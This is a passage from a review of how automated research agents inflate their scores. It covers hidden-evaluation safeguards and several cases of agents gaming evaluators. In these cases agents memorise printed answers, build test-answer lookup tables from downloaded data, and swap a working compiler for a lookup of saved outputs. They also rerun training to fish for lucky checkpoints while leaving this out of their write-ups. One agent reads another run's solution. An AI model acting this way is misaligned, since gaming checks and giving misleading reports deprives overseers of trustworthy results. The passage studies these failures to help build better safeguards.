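Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested what happens when agents lose control of the scoring, using 30 past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. In their system, eight agents, each with its own graphics processor, modify or combine programs from a population. Like many evolution strategies, the system picks parents by rank because scores from different tasks have very different scales. In a population of ten, the best program becomes the parent about 45 per cent of the time and the second-best about 27 per cent.

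The researchers call their safeguard Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search begins, they split the labelled data once, and every program uses the same split:

- 80 per cent is training data, which the agents can see.
- 10 per cent is a search set. The system scores every program on it, in a separate environment, and the agents see the score but not the labels.
- 10 per cent is a selection set. The system uses it only at the end, to choose the final program.

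The final result is then the program's percentile rank on the competition's test set, which is the share of the other leaderboard entries it would beat. In the comparison version, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores.

| Search time | Hidden evaluation | Self-reported scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
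| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

In the text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report smaller gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, which they read from a graph. The differences in the table are better to use because the paper gives both scores behind each one, with standard errors of 3.4 to 4.3 points. The gain is about 2.7 standard errors at 24 hours and about 3.6 at 72, so the effect is clear with either set of figures. The system's headline results of 81.5 and 83.1 come from a newer language model, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison with it.

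### Noise or memorisation

Earlier studies of research agents found that results peaked and then declined during long searches, and attributed the decline to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute it to noise instead. If each program uses its own validation split, a program with an easy split can displace a better one and become the parent of many others.

As evidence, they report that results kept improving for 72 hours once the evaluation was fixed and hidden. They also report that choosing the final program by its score on the search set, which the system had consulted throughout, worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on the unused selection set. If the search had gradually overfitted to the search set, choosing by the selection set should have given noticeably better programs.

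This is good evidence that a long search can reuse a hidden set without much harm, at least for three days. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong before, because Hidden Consistent Evaluation fixes the splits, hides the labels and takes the scoring away from the agents all at once. The gain could come from less noise, fewer scoring bugs or less cheating. Agents that can't see the labels can't copy them, so their steady progress doesn't show what agents do when the labels are visible. The decline with self-reported scores was also small. The percentile rank fell by half a point between 24 and 72 hours, well within the noise, and the share of runs that won a medal rose by one point.

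The same system also memorised answers when it could find them elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, it beat the published record on 11. Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the winning code and found problems in five of the 11 cases. On one question-answering task, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from the internet, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table, scoring a perfect 1.0 against a published record of 0.78. On another, all three record-beating runs had trained on data that AIRS-Bench uses for testing. The remaining problems were milder, such as starting from a model that had probably seen the test problems during its own training.

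In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) counted memorised answers directly. They needed a program for an app that checks Quran recitation. Given an error-prone transcript, the program has to identify the verses recited and split the text between them, or reject the recording if it isn't a recitation. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0.

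The researchers gave the task to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the same instructions and a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The scoring script was read-only, but the agents optimised on the same 258 recordings used for scoring, and the script printed the correct verses whenever a program got a recording wrong.

| Agent | Final scores | Experiments | Verse numbers written into the code |
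|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.088, 0.085, 0.062 | 13, 12, 13 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Codex | 0.006, 0.010, 0.005 | 30, 16, 22 | 39, 19, 41 |

All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm. Claude Code then stopped, while Codex added special cases, including one that mapped a single garbled transcript to its answer. Because two of the labels were inconsistent, the correct answers would have scored about 0.008, and two of the Codex runs scored better than that. Every verse has a six-digit number, and a script counts the distinct verse numbers in the final code, including any that serve a legitimate purpose.

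For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes at once. They held out 107 recordings, told both agents about the held-out set, stopped printing the correct answers, and isolated the runs from one another. Codex then wrote no verse numbers into its code in any of its three runs.

Codex still optimised much harder than Claude Code, and this did no visible harm. Two Codex runs reached about 0.008 on the training recordings and scored 0.08 to 0.09 on the held-out ones. Leaving out rejection errors, Codex averaged 0.085 on the held-out set and Claude Code 0.121. With rejection errors included, Codex did worse, at 0.251, but only because one run accepted a recording it should have rejected. The held-out set had two such recordings, so one mistake added 0.5 to that run's score.

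In their conclusion, the researchers say that memorisation vanished "with one paragraph of disclosure". Their design can't show that the disclosure was the cause, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. Once the script stopped printing the answers that Codex had been copying, the agents might have stopped memorising even if nobody had mentioned a held-out set. The difference between the agents is specific to these versions and this task. If the agents were equally prone to memorising, the three Codex runs would still have the three highest counts by chance one time in 20.

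Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how well the final Kaggle programs worked but didn't count the memorised answers in them. Askarbekuly and colleagues did count them, but couldn't measure the damage they caused, because the first study had no held-out recordings and the second had no memorised answers. Their runs lasted an hour at most, too short to show a decline over days, and their dataset was fixed, so no program could benefit from a lucky split. Noise may well have held back the Kaggle agents while visible answers inflated the scores on the recitation task. To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to vary the splits and label visibility independently, run for several days, and check both the held-out results and the code.

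### When the search discards the better program

The search can make exploitation worse by selecting an exploit over a legitimate program it has already found. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) records a clear case. Its 30 tasks involve building software from scratch rather than training models, but they use the same loop, in which an agent writes the code and an outer search chooses which version to develop further. The agent sees tests of individual features, while held-out tests combine those features. The written specification covers everything in both sets, and a reference program passes both.

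In one run, Codex wrote a real C compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. Later in the same search, Codex ran the test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs, and wrote a program that looked them up. The search selected this version, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. If the real compiler was the incumbent before that, the search overtuned by 43 percentage points.

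Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features separately that failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped results couldn't handle columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two pass rates a reward-hacking gap, but much of it reflects unfinished software, which an agent could produce without exploiting anything.

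The gap tended to be larger on bigger projects. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. However, code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Searching for longer did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. The search method had no consistent effect. With Codex, Karpathy's rule of keeping the best version so far produced the largest gap, and a tree search called AIDE gave the best held-out results. With OpenCode, an open-source agent run with several other models, AIDE produced the largest gap. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the average gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widening the visible tests increased the gap on the compiler task by 25 points.

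Newer models exploit evaluators less often. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan measured reward-hacking rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with several other companies' models above 10 per cent. Even low rates matter in a long search, which gives an agent many chances to hack the score and keeps any hack that scores well. If each of 100 experiments carried an independent 0.8 per cent chance of a hack, the chance of at least one would be 55 per cent. With a 4.1 per cent chance per experiment, it would be 98 per cent.

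### Reruns that turn noise into progress

An agent can also inflate a score without touching the evaluator or seeing any answers. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

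Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

When the agents stopped making progress, both reran nearly identical training runs and used the best results. This deliberately exploits the optimiser's curse, which inflates the score even when the evaluator is correct and the labels are hidden. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. Both agents also described in detail mechanisms that contributed little, and barely credited the existing methods those mechanisms were based on.

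Someone who read only the write-ups would therefore have overestimated the results. The evaluation organisation METR had already struggled to measure Sol in June. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the model could complete 11.3-hour tasks half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

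### Protecting the evaluator

Each common safeguard blocks a different route to a false improvement:

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only evaluator | Altered or self-reported scores | The agent memorises visible answers |
| Hidden labels | Copying from the evaluation data | The agent finds the same answers elsewhere |
| Reruns on fresh seeds | Lucky training runs | Every rerun shares the same error |
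| Final test with no feedback | Overfitting to the search data | The test measures the wrong thing |

The more of the program an agent can edit, the harder it is to stop it from changing the evaluator. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) let a language model change only the values of existing settings in one marked block of the training script. This protects the evaluator well but brings back the fixed search space. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) wanted their agents to make more fundamental improvements to the code of published papers, so in *AutoSOTA* they added a supervising agent that enforces rules against data leaks and changes to the test procedure. This leaves more room for new ideas, but the protection depends on the supervising model's judgement.

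Hiding the labels from an agent doesn't help if information can reach it another way. During Askarbekuly and colleagues' second study, a Codex run read a Claude Code run's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. Twice, a Claude Code run saved notes for "future runs" in the agent's long-term memory. The researchers discarded the affected runs and gave each new run a fresh copy of the files, with no history or test data.

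Jain and Linares first measure how much the score varies between seeds. When the search ends, they retrain the winner with new seeds and accept it only if it beats the baseline by a fixed multiple of that variation. On two spacecraft-control problems, the winners passed this test by many standard deviations. They also undo the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter. This can mislead if two edits do the same job, because the program works equally well with either one removed, so neither appears to matter.

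The baseline needs the same scrutiny. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The baseline had qualified for the public leaderboard at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass the company's stricter check, so the agents started from 3,290.

In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched for changes that would let a coding agent use fewer tokens. They fixed the measures of success in advance, and the searching agent could not alter them. They also froze each candidate before its held-out test and discarded any that failed rather than repairing it. The finished system used 49 per cent fewer tokens than the original and kept 94 per cent of its average score. They also report a version that scored 5 per cent higher than the original, but they picked it from several single-change versions because it had the highest average score,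 so that figure is probably too high.

Askarbekuly and colleagues acknowledge that they also used held-out results to choose the program that now runs in their app. It scored 0.079, against 0.760 for the hand-built system it replaced, a roughly tenfold improvement. But 0.5 of the old system's score came from a single recording that it should have rejected. Without the rejection errors, the scores are 0.079 and 0.26, closer to a threefold improvement.
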